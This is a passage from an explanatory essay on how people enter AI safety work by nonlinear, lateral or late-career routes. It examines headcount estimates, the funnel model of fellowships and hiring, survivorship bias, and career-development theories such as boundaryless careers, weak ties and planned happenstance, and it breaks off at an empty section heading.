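# Nonlinear, Lateral and Late-Career Routes into AI Safety Work

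## What counts as AI safety work, a staged funnel and a nonlinear route

AI safety is the effort to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, especially catastrophic harm. A few dozen people worked on it full time in 2017 and more than a thousand did by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Field-builders, who try to enlarge the field, mostly plan around a simple sequence in which a newcomer hears about the subject, takes a course, wins a fellowship and finds a job. Plenty of people now in the field arrived some other way, after holding university chairs, spending twenty years in another trade, or teaching themselves at home on their savings. These people are fairly easy to find and interview, but it is much harder to learn how many others tried the same routes and failed.

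### What the work covers

80,000 Hours uses "AI safety work" to mean any work on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, technical or otherwise. Its companion guide, *AI safety technical research*, covers the scientists and engineers who do the technical work at AI companies, universities and independent nonprofits. Empirical researchers experiment on existing systems, for example by testing whether a model has dangerous abilities or trying to work out why it behaves as it does (interpretability). Theoretical researchers prove theorems and reason about systems that don't exist yet.

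In both camps, a research lead proposes projects and sets the direction, while contributors carry out the projects. 80,000 Hours reports that the vast majority of leads have a PhD, but a strong software engineer from outside the field can apply for an empirical contributor job straight away, even without a background in machine learning (building programs that learn from data).

Governance covers laws, technical standards and company policies, along with the research and campaigning behind them. People in governance work for organizations ranging from regulators, such as the European AI Office, to protest groups, such as PauseAI.

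The field also needs operations staff to handle hiring, money and events, and managers to keep researchers productive. It has many early-career people but few seasoned managers, and 80,000 Hours observes that experienced staff sometimes manage because nobody else can. Someone who has run teams elsewhere for fifteen years has management experience the field lacks, though the shortage alone doesn't tell us whether employers hire such people.

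AI safety has no clear boundary. Much relevant university research isn't labelled "safety", and experts argue over where to draw the line between making a system safer and making it more capable. A professor who has spent a decade studying inputs that fool image classifiers could "enter" the field just by describing the same research differently in a grant application. Any count of entrants therefore depends on whether it includes researchers like this.

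### How many people do it

The best-known headcount, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates a total of about 1,100 full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). Roughly 600 are in technical work and 500 in other work. His estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 other.

McAleese listed every organisation he could find, 70 technical and 49 non-technical, and estimated the staff of each. He looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output and then, by his own description, made an intuitive guess. He fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to the technical staff, which would bring their number to about 730 one year later. That rate probably understates past growth, because his model gives each organisation its present staff from the day it was founded. This inflates the early years. In the model, for example, Google DeepMind has 30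 safety researchers in 2010.

McAleese's estimate of 1,100 may be too low. One commenter noticed that his new figures for past years were consistently higher than his old ones, and inferred that today's figure might be too low by 50 to 100%. That inference is shaky, because part of the upward revision came from the change of model just described, which has no bearing on the present. But other evidence also suggests an undercount. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who took part in courses from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now have full-time AI safety roles. In a field of 1,100, about nine in ten workers would be BlueDot alumni, which is hard to believe. Either BlueDot's alumni figure uses a looser definition of the work or the field is bigger than McAleese's list.

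The figures for the AI companies are also uncertain. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a newer, narrower count of safety staff at four of them in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026). Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column on a news-digest site, gives her tally as about 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. McAleese counts 105 technical and governance staff at the first three and has no entry for xAI. Replacing his figure with Olson's raises the total to about 1,370, but the two may not be counting the same jobs. Mentat points out that the tally doesn't define "safety", so it could include people who moderate abusive content. These sources don't support an estimate much more precise than 1,100 to 2,200.

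For the study of unusual routes, McAleese's method matters more than his total, because a list of organisations will tend to miss people who have no organisation. Only two of his technical entries are individuals working under their own names, and he acknowledged that he could be missing staff who work on safety some of the time. The people whose routes are in question here, independent researchers and academics who have only partly moved into safety, are the most likely to be missing from the list.

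### The standard sequence

People can first encounter AI safety through a podcast, a book, a worried friend or a student group. The next step is an introductory course, often online and part-time. BlueDot, which has a staff of seven, has reached more than 7,000 people through such courses. The third step is a fellowship, which gives newcomers a stipend, a mentor and a project for a few months. The last step is a first job at a company, a nonprofit, a university or a government body.

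MATS, one of the largest fellowships in the third stage, had 446 alumni by early 2026, and its summer programme that year ran from June to August. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd, the host notes that in practice applicants need some tangible research output before they apply. Newcomers therefore face an unofficial step between course and fellowship, in which they have to find a way to do research without the mentor or stipend a fellowship provides.

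There are many fellows relative to the size of the field they hope to join. Kairos and Constellation, which support newcomers, estimated that about 2,000 research fellows and 300 others would train in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. The number of individuals is smaller because some people do more than one fellowship.

A staged funnel is a model in which people pass through a fixed order of stages, from first hearing of AI safety to working on it, and some drop out at each one. The funnel image comes from sales and marketing, where it shows that only a few of many prospects end up buying. Organisers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good, borrowed it for recruiting in the 2010s. Field-builders, many of them from that movement, brought it into AI safety.

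Employers have not adopted the funnel model. Google DeepMind's safety team once gave a rough test for research engineers, under which anyone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours and shared the team's interests was probably worth an interview. A hiring manager at Anthropic set the bar at writing a complex new feature for a major machine-learning library, or fixing a very serious bug in one, within a few weeks. The Alignment Research Center, a theoretical group, said it would consider people with no research background at all. None of these criteria, all collected by 80,000 Hours, includes a course or a fellowship. They allow for side entry, which means joining at a late stage without having passed through the earlier ones. The two engineering tests are now dated because AI coding agents do much of what they measured. According to The Cognitive Revolution,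 such agents have begun to lower the engineering barrier to research.

Some jobs have almost no standard sequence of steps leading to them. 80,000 Hours finds that beginners can explore research and policy in reliable ways, but that field-building has no single pipeline and few programmes that train people. Someone who enters field-building from event management has therefore not bypassed an established route.

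### Five departures from the sequence

The people in these examples are invented.

- A lateral move is a move into AI safety from another field or job at about the same level of seniority. *Invented example:* a senior engineer on a search-engine team takes a senior engineering post at a safety nonprofit.
- Late-career entry comes after roughly fifteen or more years of other professional work; mid-career entry comes after roughly five to fifteen. *Invented example:* a hospital administrator of 22 years' standing becomes head of operations at a research institute.
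- Re-entry is a return to AI safety work after a period outside it. *Invented example:* a governance researcher leaves for a bank, stays four years and comes back to write safety standards.
- A sudden switch is a change of direction within months of some event. *Invented example:* a translator tries a new chatbot in March and by July has resigned to work on AI policy.
- Entry through independent research means doing safety research without an employer, usually on savings or a small grant, until the results lead to a post or to steady funding. *Invented example:* a physics teacher spends a year on interpretability experiments, publishes them online and gets a job offer.

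A sudden switch starts with what career researchers call a career shock, a disruptive event that is largely outside a person's control and makes them reconsider their career. A capability shock is a career shock in which an AI system does something the person did not expect so soon.

One person can fit several of these descriptions, because "late-career" refers to years worked, "lateral" to rank and "sudden" to speed. A 55-year-old chemistry professor might read about a new model, drop her old subject within a term and start publishing on AI evaluation. Her move would be sudden, late-career and lateral. If a survey found 40% of respondents in one category and 35% in another, adding the two figures could therefore count some people twice.

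A long career doesn't rule out the standard stages either. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for people outside the usual hiring channels, includes a paid Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. It also includes M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, so someone can be both a late entrant and a fellow.

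"Nonlinear" describes only the order of a person's steps. Calling a route nonlinear does not imply that the person had unusual drive or that they failed to get into the programmes.

### What successful people cannot tell us

Suppose an interviewer finds all ten people who have ever entered AI safety through independent research. The next person's odds depend on how many people tried. If 20 tried, half succeeded. If 200 tried, the success rate is 5%, and if 2,000 tried, it is 0.5%. The ten interviews would be the same in each case. Survivorship bias is the error of learning about a route only from people who completed it, and interviewing more of them doesn't correct it.

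The same error spoils advice about *how* to succeed. Suppose nine of the ten people who succeeded had a year's savings when they began, and another 190 people tried and failed. We can't tell whether savings helped without knowing how many of those 190 also had them. If 171 did, then 9 of 180 savers and 1 of 20 non-savers succeeded, which is 5% of each group, and savings made no difference. If only 95 did, the success rates were about 9% for savers and 1% for non-savers, and savings seem to have mattered a great deal.

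Real claims in this area often have the same gap. 80,000 Hours has seen "exceptionally talented people" move in from other quantitative fields, sometimes in less than a year. This shows that a fast move is possible, but not how often people attempt one. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, surveyed several hundred people already in the field, and over 60% named a specific field-building project among the main influences on their choice of path. The sample excluded people whom those projects had put off the field, and 80,000 Hours, which cites the survey, concedes that it is hard to survey people who don't get involved.

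Evidence about routes can mislead if it leaves out the people who failed. Surveys of current workers leave them out. These surveys can show what share of the field came from, say, software engineering, but a large share may only mean that many engineers applied. Biographies and case histories also omit people who failed and tend to cover famous people, though they are good for establishing the order and dates of a person's steps. Publication counts can date a professor's change of subject without relying on anyone's memory, but they don't show the motive, and they still depend on deciding what counts as "safety", which is difficult.

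Grant records are a better source for success rates because funders record recipients' names before anyone knows how things will turn out. A transition grant covers living costs while a person retrains or looks for work in the field. Following up every recipient would give a success rate, at least for people whom a funder thought worth backing. Interviews can also include people who don't succeed, if the interviewer finds them while they are still trying. Interviews with employers show what they say they want, which may differ from whom they hire.

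Only a trial can show what an entry scheme adds. If a programme has more suitable applicants than places and chooses among them by lottery, any later difference between those who got in and those who didn't is due to the programme or to chance. Without a trial, people have to guess. 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, but this estimate depends entirely on the assumption that its courses made each of those nearly 1,000 alumni around 10% more likely to join the field.

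## What a staged funnel assumes, and where it miscounts

In a staged funnel, the number of people who end up working on AI safety is the number who start, multiplied by the share who get through each stage:

W = S × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

W is the number of workers, S is the number of starters, and each r is a conversion rate, the fraction of people at one stage who reach the next. Suppose 1,000 people start an introductory course. If 20% of them go on to do a research project, 30% of those complete a fellowship, and 50% of the fellows find a job in the field, there will be 200 people with projects, 60 fellows and 30 workers.

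The funnel calculation is right only if everyone enters through the course and goes through each stage once, in the same order. The conversion rates must also stay the same over time and as the number of people grows, and the people who get through must be the kind the field is short of.

Rates often don't hold steady. If employers in the example have only 30 vacancies, 100 extra starters produce six extra fellows and no extra workers, and the last rate drops from 0.5 to about 0.45. Likewise, when a fellowship has a fixed number of places, its acceptance rate falls as applications rise. MATS accepted about a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, so a plan still based on the older rate would have been off by a factor of nearly eight. But in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what the field has published about hiring, Weronika Żurek (2026) notes that many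 fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. At those programmes, more good applicants would probably mean more fellows.

### Side entrants and repeat fellows

Now suppose that 20 engineers skip the course, the project and the fellowship and apply straight for jobs. Half of them succeed, the same share as among the fellows. The formula needs an extra term for each stage at which people can join:

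W = S × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ + E₂ × r₂ × r₃ + E₃ × r₃

E₂ is the number of people who join in time to apply for a fellowship, and E₃ is the number who join in time to apply for a job. Here E₂ is zero and E₃ is 20, so the engineers add 10 workers and the total is 40.

A planner who doesn't know about the engineers sees 1,000 starters and 40 workers, and calculates a success rate of 4%. The true rate for starters is 3%, because ten of the workers are engineers who didn't take the course. If the planner adds 100 places expecting four more workers, the course will produce only three.

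The same mistake can make a planner overlook a more efficient way to add workers. Each extra engineer who applies adds half a worker on average and each extra starter adds 0.03, so one extra engineer adds about as many workers as 17 extra starters. A spreadsheet with only one entrance doesn't allow that comparison. In practice, engineers might convert at a very different rate from fellows, and the next 20 might do worse than the last 20, so side entrants need their own rates.

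A similar error turns up in real data. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small project teams under a research mentor. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* traced 101 participants and found 21 who had first published work on AI or AI safety after the camp. Counting all of them as conversions would give a rate of 21%. But 13 of them already had research experience in AI or a related field, so they had covered much of the route before they arrived. The assessment excluded them, which left eight people whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

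Arb settled on a conversion rate of 5 to 10%. It chose this less flattering figure even though the camp's organisers commissioned the work and Arb's directors are alumni, which makes the estimate more credible. Survey results were no more conclusive. Four of 24 respondents (17%) called the camp pivotal, but the figure falls to 1.6% if nobody who ignored the survey would have agreed.

People who repeat a stage cause a different miscount. Suppose that only 50 people completed the 60 fellowships in the example, because ten of them did two each. The same 30 people get jobs through this route. The success rate is 50% per fellowship but 60% per person. If eight of the ten repeat fellows are among those who get jobs, and each programme reports on its own alumni, the programmes will report a total of 38 placements, eight more than the number of people who got jobs.

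One commenter on the Arb assessment described a route of this kind. They left a job, spent four months on an AI Safety Camp project while taking an introductory course, went through two rounds of MATS and then did independent research on a grant. That person is an alumnus of three programmes and started research before finishing the introductory course. In one collection of 647 fellowship alumni, about a fifth had done more than one fellowship.

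Overlap also makes cost comparisons unreliable. Arb Research put the camp's cost per new researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000, and a year's grant for someone retraining at about $53,000. But as Arb points out, programmes at different stages complement each other. If someone needs both the camp and the retraining year, the total cost is the sum of the two.

### The case for counting in stages

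A planner can use even a crude funnel to decide where to act. Because the rates multiply, a 10% improvement at any stage adds the same three workers to the 30 who came through the course, so it makes sense to start with the cheapest improvement. When the engineers are included, improving the last stage adds the most workers. Raising its rate from 0.5 to 0.55 adds four in total, because better hiring also helps side entrants, while a better course doesn't.

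A funnel also gives people quantities to measure and dispute. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, commissioned a model for comparing field-building programmes. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, a year's work by a research scientist of average ability on a topic of standard relevance. Work by better researchers or on more relevant topics counts for more. The modellers estimate how many such years a programme adds, compared with not running it, and divide by the cost. They estimated 140 quality-adjusted research years per million dollars for a student group and 3,300 for a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

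The model's results depend heavily on an assumption about timing. The modellers value each year's research 20% less than the previous year's, so one year of work today equals about six years of work eight years from now, roughly when an undergraduate might finish a PhD. This favours programmes for people who can already do research. Someone who expects later research to be more useful, because it can draw on better models and ideas, can use a lower discount rate and may rank the programmes differently. The Center warns that its model gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists and leaves out the way programmes affect one another.

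The strongest argument for the funnel is that the field grew while people were organising recruitment, and that recruitment plausibly caused much of the growth. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the growth to public interest in large language models but doubts that the field would have grown nearly as much without active field-building. Acelas (2025) gives a similar account in *How did the AI Safety talent pipeline come to work so well?* Before 2016, a few writers made the case for the work. Over the next five years or so, their keenest readers gained experience by doing it and by running early programmes. When AI became big news from 2022 onwards, arguments and programmes were ready for the people who came looking. Acelas calls this explanation naive and asks readers what is missing. If this explanation is right, public interest and organised recruitment each increased the other's effect,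 and no one can say how much of the growth either caused.

Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, published the fullest evidence in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). It gives more detail on the Coefficient Giving survey in which 60% of respondents named a field-building project among their main influences. Respondents listed their top four influences without prompting, and could include a partner or plain curiosity. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named 80,000 Hours and 12% named an effective altruism conference. The survey, which Bergal's team ran partly to evaluate its own grants, covered people working, or likely to work, on any global catastrophic risk. Even in this favourable sample, four in ten listed no programme that the team was funding.

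Bergal also collected career histories, and some of them suggest that programmes matter but that people don't always take them in order. Max Nadeau went to a retreat in the San Francisco Bay Area, expecting to be in the area for three days. Someone there offered him a post as a teaching assistant on a machine-learning bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material himself. He stayed for six weeks, turned the post into an internship at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and later got a job at Coefficient Giving. Organised recruitment helped him at nearly every step, but he joined the bootcamp as a teacher rather than a student.

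Two objections in the comments on Bergal's essay affect the arithmetic. The first is that the formula leaves out time. One reader guessed that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers, which would be a reason to spend less on the early stages. Another asked whether the time left before very powerful AI arrives should count against field-building. Bergal answered that newcomers often do useful work in under a year, so the time left matters mainly for programmes aimed at school pupils. The second objection came from readers who worried that recruits end up making AI more powerful. A funnel counts these recruits as lost between stages, but on this view the planner should subtract them from the total.

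### What the fellowship figures can bear

Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete fellowships in 2026. This matches the estimate of about 2,300 from Kairos and Constellation, but she gives no source for the range, so the two figures may not be independent. She also reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, citing her own then-unpublished research. Żurek had been around the field for only four months, and says her review relies heavily on the few organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS.

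MATS itself is a little less selective than that. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 (5.5%) received offers, according to an unsigned analysis of fellow selection at MATS (2026).

A 3% acceptance rate can understate the share of applicants who get in somewhere, because people apply to several programmes and every rejection counts separately. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of ten fellowships would have a 26% chance of at least one offer. For most people the real chance is probably lower, because programmes look for similar things and tend to turn down the same applicants.

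Żurek also cites the most encouraging figure for the last stage. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety and 10% founded organisations. She thinks other fellowships are unlikely to do much better and may do worse, especially short or remote ones.

An older survey shows how much a figure like this can leave out. In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes responded to a survey, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 78% said they worked on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) or on keeping control of AI systems. Only 49% of respondents had a job or internship in the field, and the other 29% were doing independent research. The response rate implies about 157 alumni in all, so the share working in the field could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the 85 who didn't reply were, to 90%, if all of them were.

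The people who replied may not have been typical. Only one of them (1.4%) said they worked on making AI more capable. The full report from MATS lists three alumni in that category, two of whom replied too late for the statistics. But a commenter from MATS, writing under Bergal's essay in 2026, put the ratio of alumni in safety jobs to alumni in capabilities jobs at eight to one, while the survey implies more than fifty to one. The later ratio comes from tracking careers over time, and alumni in capabilities jobs may have been less inclined to answer the survey.

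The 80% figure can't apply to fellowships in general. If 80% of 2,300 fellows took up safety work, the field would gain 1,840 people in a year. That would nearly double it even on the highest estimate of its present size, about 2,200, whereas McAleese's fitted growth rate for technical staff was 21% a year. Most fellowships must place a smaller share of their fellows than MATS does, unless many fellows complete more than one fellowship, already had safety jobs, or do work that doesn't put them on an organisation's staff list.

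### Selecting researchers when other people are scarcer

Christopher Clay argued in 2025 that the programmes were selecting the wrong people. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, only three of them for people who didn't want to be researchers. Those three were also the hardest to enter, with none accepting more than 2% of applicants. In a survey, 25 leaders in effective altruism had ranked leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the skills most worth recruiting. They were speaking for effective altruism as a whole, so their ranking may not apply to AI safety, but the people Clay talked to in that field broadly agreed with it.

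The formula's W doesn't distinguish between types of worker. If the field needs 20 researchers and 20 managers but the stages supply 40 researchers, the planner records 40 workers while the 20 management jobs stay empty.

Clay thought the mismatch did further harm. The field loses people who just miss a fellowship at the 94th percentile for research but might be at the 99th for government work or advocacy. Many of the people who now run organisations entered the field through research, so they are relying on their second-best skill. Newcomers who see only research fellowships also conclude that research is the only way in.

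Clay illustrated the effect on hiring with two applicants for a senior management job. One did MATS, became a researcher and later managed other researchers. The other got an MBA, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. He expected many employers to doubt the second applicant's commitment, no matter how much that person had done for the cause in their spare time.

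An experienced hiring manager replied that, knowing only this much, they would also pick the researcher, but for a different reason. They could teach a researcher to manage people adequately, but couldn't teach a manager enough of the technical side to decide which work should come first. They set a low bar for commitment and had hired at least four people who looked less committed on paper than either applicant. But they admitted that two or three of those four might not have been hired if the person reading their applications hadn't recognised what made them stand out, whereas readers recognise MATS.

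That admission supports Clay's argument, because it means the fellowship works as a credential whether or not it improves anyone. The point about technical judgement is a good one for jobs leading research teams, but much weaker for a lobbyist or a head of finance. A mathematician and former civil servant agreed with it, and had once taught maths to non-technical staff at an effective altruism organisation, all of whom dropped out.

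Another commenter suggested that the imbalance comes not only from neglect but also from employers' hesitation to take on trainees in operations. A beginner who botches payroll or a visa can do an organisation real damage, while a beginner's weak research seldom hurts anybody.

Later evidence mostly supports Clay on where the shortages are. Żurek finds a shortage of research managers, senior operations staff and senior researchers who can mentor, though she relies partly on interviews and anecdotes. 80,000 Hours reports that one round of a policy fellowship at IAPS, a policy institute, drew thousands of applications, while the job of helping to run the fellowship attracted only a few qualified people. Programmes have started to respond. MATS (2026) opened a track for founders and field-builders in its autumn round, and Clay's count of three non-research fellowships is probably out of date.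 But the forecast for 2026 was still about seven research fellows for every non-research fellow.

The stages may not be especially good at picking researchers either. Across three MATS cohorts, the information in applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. The unsigned analysis at MATS also found that a standard coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. These weak relationships are partly to be expected, because mentors rated only people who had passed the selection, and differences among them are small. Still, many of the people just below the cut were probably about as good as those just above it.

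### Faults a better model can mend

Extra entrances are easy to add to a staged funnel. Employers can ask each new recruit which stages they went through, and planners can then give each entrance its own term and rate. Loops take more work, because programmes have to keep a shared record of people instead of adding up places. The model also needs a probability for each move, including moving backwards or repeating a stage. Planners can update rates that drift, and can draw separate funnels for researchers, managers and policy staff. Somebody could collect the data for all these repairs, because the people concerned have at some point applied for something.

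People who never encounter the programmes leave no such trace. Suppose 15 more people in the example entered the field without taking a course, winning a fellowship or answering an advertisement. One might be a professor who switched her laboratory to safety research. The funnel's records would still show 40 workers. A thorough headcount could find the other 15, but not how many people had tried the same thing and given up, so the planner would have no rate to put in the formula. Neither count would include people who would have been good at the work but never heard of it.

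Żurek and her readers argued over a group like this. She had written that there were close to no pools of experienced field-builders outside AI safety, apart from effective altruism's own organisers. When a reader questioned this, she answered that such people exist but have no common network, and no shared job title for an employer to search for. Another commenter still found the claim astounding, since the environmental, labour, religious and other movements together have tens of thousands of organisers, many in networks that are present on LinkedIn. This commenter suggested that the field might be looking in the wrong places. Nobody in the exchange gave figures on how many such people would move into AI safety if asked.

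## Career theories built for changes of direction

A staged funnel describes how a field recruits. Psychologists and management researchers have studied how a person's career develops for about seventy years, and an early, influential theory also divided careers into stages.

In the 1950s, the American psychologist Donald Super divided life into five career stages. Careers New Zealand's *Super's theory* lists them as growth (birth to 14), exploration (15 to 24), establishment (25 to 44), maintenance (45 to 64) and decline (65 and over). Super later renamed the last one "disengagement", according to lecture notes from Troy University. He thought people form a picture of themselves in childhood and look for work that fits it. They try out occupations in their late teens and early twenties, settle into one, and then spend decades maintaining and improving their position.

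Super held that people go through the career stages again whenever they change careers, and that their maturity in an occupation may not match their age. His theory can therefore describe a hospital administrator who moves into AI safety at 50, though a strict reading of the stages would leave little room for such a move. This flexibility makes the theory more realistic and harder to refute. It still predicts that the administrator will explore the new field before settling in it.

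Super's stages suited an economy in which large firms offered jobs for life. In *Tales of the unexpected*, Akkermans, Seibert and Mol (2018) describe how corporate restructuring in the 1980s made that model hard to sustain. They also note that later writers often misquoted a 1989 definition by three careers researchers, who called a career "the evolving sequence of a person's work experiences over time", by replacing "evolving" with "unfolding". "Unfolding" implies that a career has an internal logic from the start, which loses the original sense that it can change in response to events.

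### Boundaryless and protean careers

Michael Arthur and Denise Rousseau popularised the boundaryless career in a 1996 book. In *The future of boundaryless careers*, a later chapter they wrote with Suellen Littleton, they describe a shift from "pre-ordained and linear development" to paths that keep changing. They gave the term six meanings. A career can be boundaryless because the person:

- moves between employers;
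- has a reputation outside the present employer, as academics do;
- relies on outside contacts for work or information;
- departs from the usual ladder of promotions;
- turns down opportunities for personal or family reasons;
- sees their future as open, whatever the constraints.

Portable career capital, meaning skills, contacts and a reputation that other employers value, lets a person leave without starting again at the bottom. If the theory holds, lateral moves should be common among people whose career capital is useful elsewhere and rare among those whose knowledge is of one firm's procedures.

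Douglas Hall named the protean career after Proteus, the Greek sea god who could change shape. Protean people manage their own careers, and they judge success by their own values more than by pay or rank. *How do self-direction and values-drive of protean career orientation determine career outcomes?* treats these two parts separately. When their work and their values diverge, protean people change one or the other without waiting for an employer to suggest it. On this theory, we would expect people to enter AI safety because they think the work matters, and some to accept lower pay or status to do it. A move to a well-paid job at an AI company is weak evidence for or against the theory, because the person could have made it for the values, the money or both.

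Most tests of the two theories use questionnaires about attitudes. Hirschi and Koen (2021) note in *Contemporary career orientations* that researchers assume these attitudes drive people's choices. The assumption needs checking, because a successful career change may well make someone feel self-directed.

*Protean and boundaryless career orientations* (2019), a review by Brenton Wiernik and Jack Kostal, pooled the results of many studies to examine how these attitudes relate to each other and whether they predict anything important. Their work points to a different way of dividing them, which *Proactive career orientation and physical mobility preference* (2021) sets out. Self-direction, being driven by values and enjoying work across organisational boundaries form a single "proactive" orientation, which is independent of whether someone prefers to change employers or stay put.

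The distinction is useful for AI safety. A professor who switches her laboratory to safety research may be highly proactive without changing employer. A survey that counted only job moves would miss her, and one that measured only attitudes couldn't distinguish her from someone who had resigned. *The evolution of the boundaryless career concept* (2006), by Sherry Sullivan and Arthur, had already separated physical from psychological mobility.

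In *A meta-analytic investigation of demographic differences*, Kostal and Wiernik also looked at who holds these attitudes and found mostly small differences between groups. Age and education mattered more, and the attitudes did not change at a steady rate with age. Whether the attitudes benefit people is less clear. Findings have been inconsistent, and a more recent meta-analysis, *Understanding the career and job outcomes of contemporary career attitudes*, offers two reasons: researchers have defined the attitudes loosely, and the conditions behind traditional careers with one employer have not completely gone away.

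Ricardo Rodrigues and David Guest had made the latter point in 2010, using figures on job tenure, the time people stay with one employer. If workers had begun moving freely between firms, average tenure should have fallen a great deal, but it changed less than the theory suggests. This is good evidence against a general change in working life, but it doesn't settle what happens in AI safety, because a field of one or two thousand people could consist entirely of job-changers without noticeably affecting a national average.

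Defenders can also reply that tenure bears on only one of the six meanings. *Beyond the duality between bounded and boundaryless careers* reports that Martin Gubler, John Arnold and Crispin Coombs made a similar complaint about existing questionnaires, which concentrate on moves between employers. But nearly everyone fits at least one of the six meanings, so a researcher has to choose one before collecting data.

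Kerr Inkson and colleagues objected in 2012 that boundaryless career theory gives individuals too much credit for their own careers and neglects what keeps them from moving. An engineer may have portable skills and strong convictions but also a mortgage, a partner who can't relocate and a visa that depends on her employer. Arthur and Rousseau did allow for family, and included turning down a job for family reasons among their six meanings of "boundaryless". But a family that keeps someone from taking a job is itself a boundary, so this meaning rather supports the objection. For AI safety, the criticism is a reason to ask people who wanted to move into the field but didn't what stopped them.

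### Do acquaintances help people change jobs?

People who change fields also need to hear about openings in places where they have never worked. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that acquaintances, or "weak ties", are especially useful for this because they tend to know people and hear news that a person's close friends do not.

LinkedIn has tested the idea in experiments on more than 20 million members. In 2015 and 2019, it randomly assigned members to different versions of People You May Know, a feature that recommends new connections. Some versions produced more weak ties than others. Members formed about two billion new connections and started 600,000 new jobs during the experiments. Random assignment matters because ambitious or sociable people may both make more contacts and find more jobs, which would make contacts look useful even if they had no effect.

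The analysts measured the strength of a tie partly by the overlap between two people's contacts:

overlap = M / (Dᵢ + Dⱼ − M − 2)

M is the number of contacts the two people share, and Dᵢ and Dⱼ are each person's total. Subtracting 2 removes the two people from each other's lists. If both have 100 contacts and share ten, the overlap is 10/188, or about 5%. The analysts also counted the messages each pair exchanged. They recorded a "job transmission" when one person joined a company where the other had already worked for at least a year, if the two had been connected for at least a year by then.

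Strong ties looked more useful in simple correlations, but the experimental comparison found that weaker ties helped more. Adding a connection with more shared contacts was more likely to lead to a job, up to about ten shared contacts, after which the chance fell. When tie strength was measured by messages, connections between people who communicated least had the largest effect. Weak ties also led to more job applications than strong ties in industries that use a lot of software, while strong ties did better in less digital industries.

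An engineer hoping to enter AI safety might therefore gain more from a few acquaintances in the field than from her closer ties to present colleagues. The experiments don't quite show this, because they measured moves between employers, most of which probably stay within an occupation. A job transmission also doesn't prove that the contact passed on any information. The field is also small, and may be so tightly connected that a newcomer who knows one person soon shares contacts with everyone.

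### Planned happenstance and chaos theory

Kathleen Mitchell, Al Levin and John Krumboltz gave chance a larger role in their 1999 theory of planned happenstance. It starts from the observation that people can't foresee most of their opportunities but can put themselves where opportunities are likely to arise. The University of St Andrews' *Planned Happenstance; or, not having a plan* (2024) quotes Krumboltz's advice to take up varied activities, stay alert to alternatives and learn the skills each new activity needs. He also recommended taking risks even when rejection is possible. McMaster University's *Planned happenstance and your career* (2023), a worksheet for graduates, lists the five traits the theory calls for: curiosity, persistence, flexibility, optimism and risk-taking.

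Small chances add up, as when someone applies to several fellowships. If each talk, course or conversation has an independent 2% chance of leading to a job, ten of them give an 18% chance of at least one job, and fifty give 64%. Curiosity leads people to make more attempts, persistence keeps them trying after rejections, and flexibility lets them accept a job they hadn't been looking for.

The theory predicts that entrants will often trace their route to an unplanned meeting, and that people with the five traits will benefit more from such meetings. Because of survivorship bias, interviews with successful entrants can't test the prediction about traits.

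Robert Pryor and Jim Bright went further with their chaos theory of careers, first published in 2003. They treat a career as a complex system in which family, health, employers, the economy and much else affect one another. Outcomes feed back into later choices, and a small event can have disproportionately large effects. Bright and Pryor (2019), in *The Chaos Theory of Careers*, look back on the theory's first fifteen years.

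Pryor and Bright borrow from mathematics the idea of an attractor, a pattern that a system tends to settle into. In a career, a point attractor is a fixed goal, such as becoming a surgeon. A pendulum attractor is a swing between two alternatives, and a torus attractor is a routine that repeats with small variations. A strange attractor has a recognisable pattern that never repeats exactly and can change abruptly. Pryor and Bright think real careers are mostly strange attractors, and that people get into trouble by treating them as one of the other kinds.

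Critics say the chaos theory of careers predicts nothing. It can describe a steady career as a torus and a sudden switch as a strange attractor, so no career could count against it. Akkermans and colleagues make the related complaint that neither chaos theory nor happenstance theory explains *how* an unexpected event changes a career.

In mathematics, a chaotic system can follow a rule as simple as x → 4x(1 − x), where each result becomes the next x. Starting from 0.200, the eighth step gives 0.40, while starting from 0.201 gives 0.13. Anyone with the rule and an exact starting point can still calculate every step. Pryor and Bright apply the unpredictability of chaos to careers without an equation that would let someone check it.

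In their defence, they developed the theory mainly for career counselling, where telling a client that plans often fail can be useful advice. The theory also rules out reliable long-range forecasts. If a questionnaire given to students at 22 could reliably identify who would be working in AI safety at 45, that would be strong evidence against it. But a failed forecast would only weakly support it, because missing information or randomness would also make forecasts fail. Torpy (2017), in *How do chance and uncertainty influence the career development of adults?*, explored whether the theory was a suitable way to understand Australian workers' experiences of chance. It could be suitable for that without being able to forecast anything.

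### Trying out a new working identity

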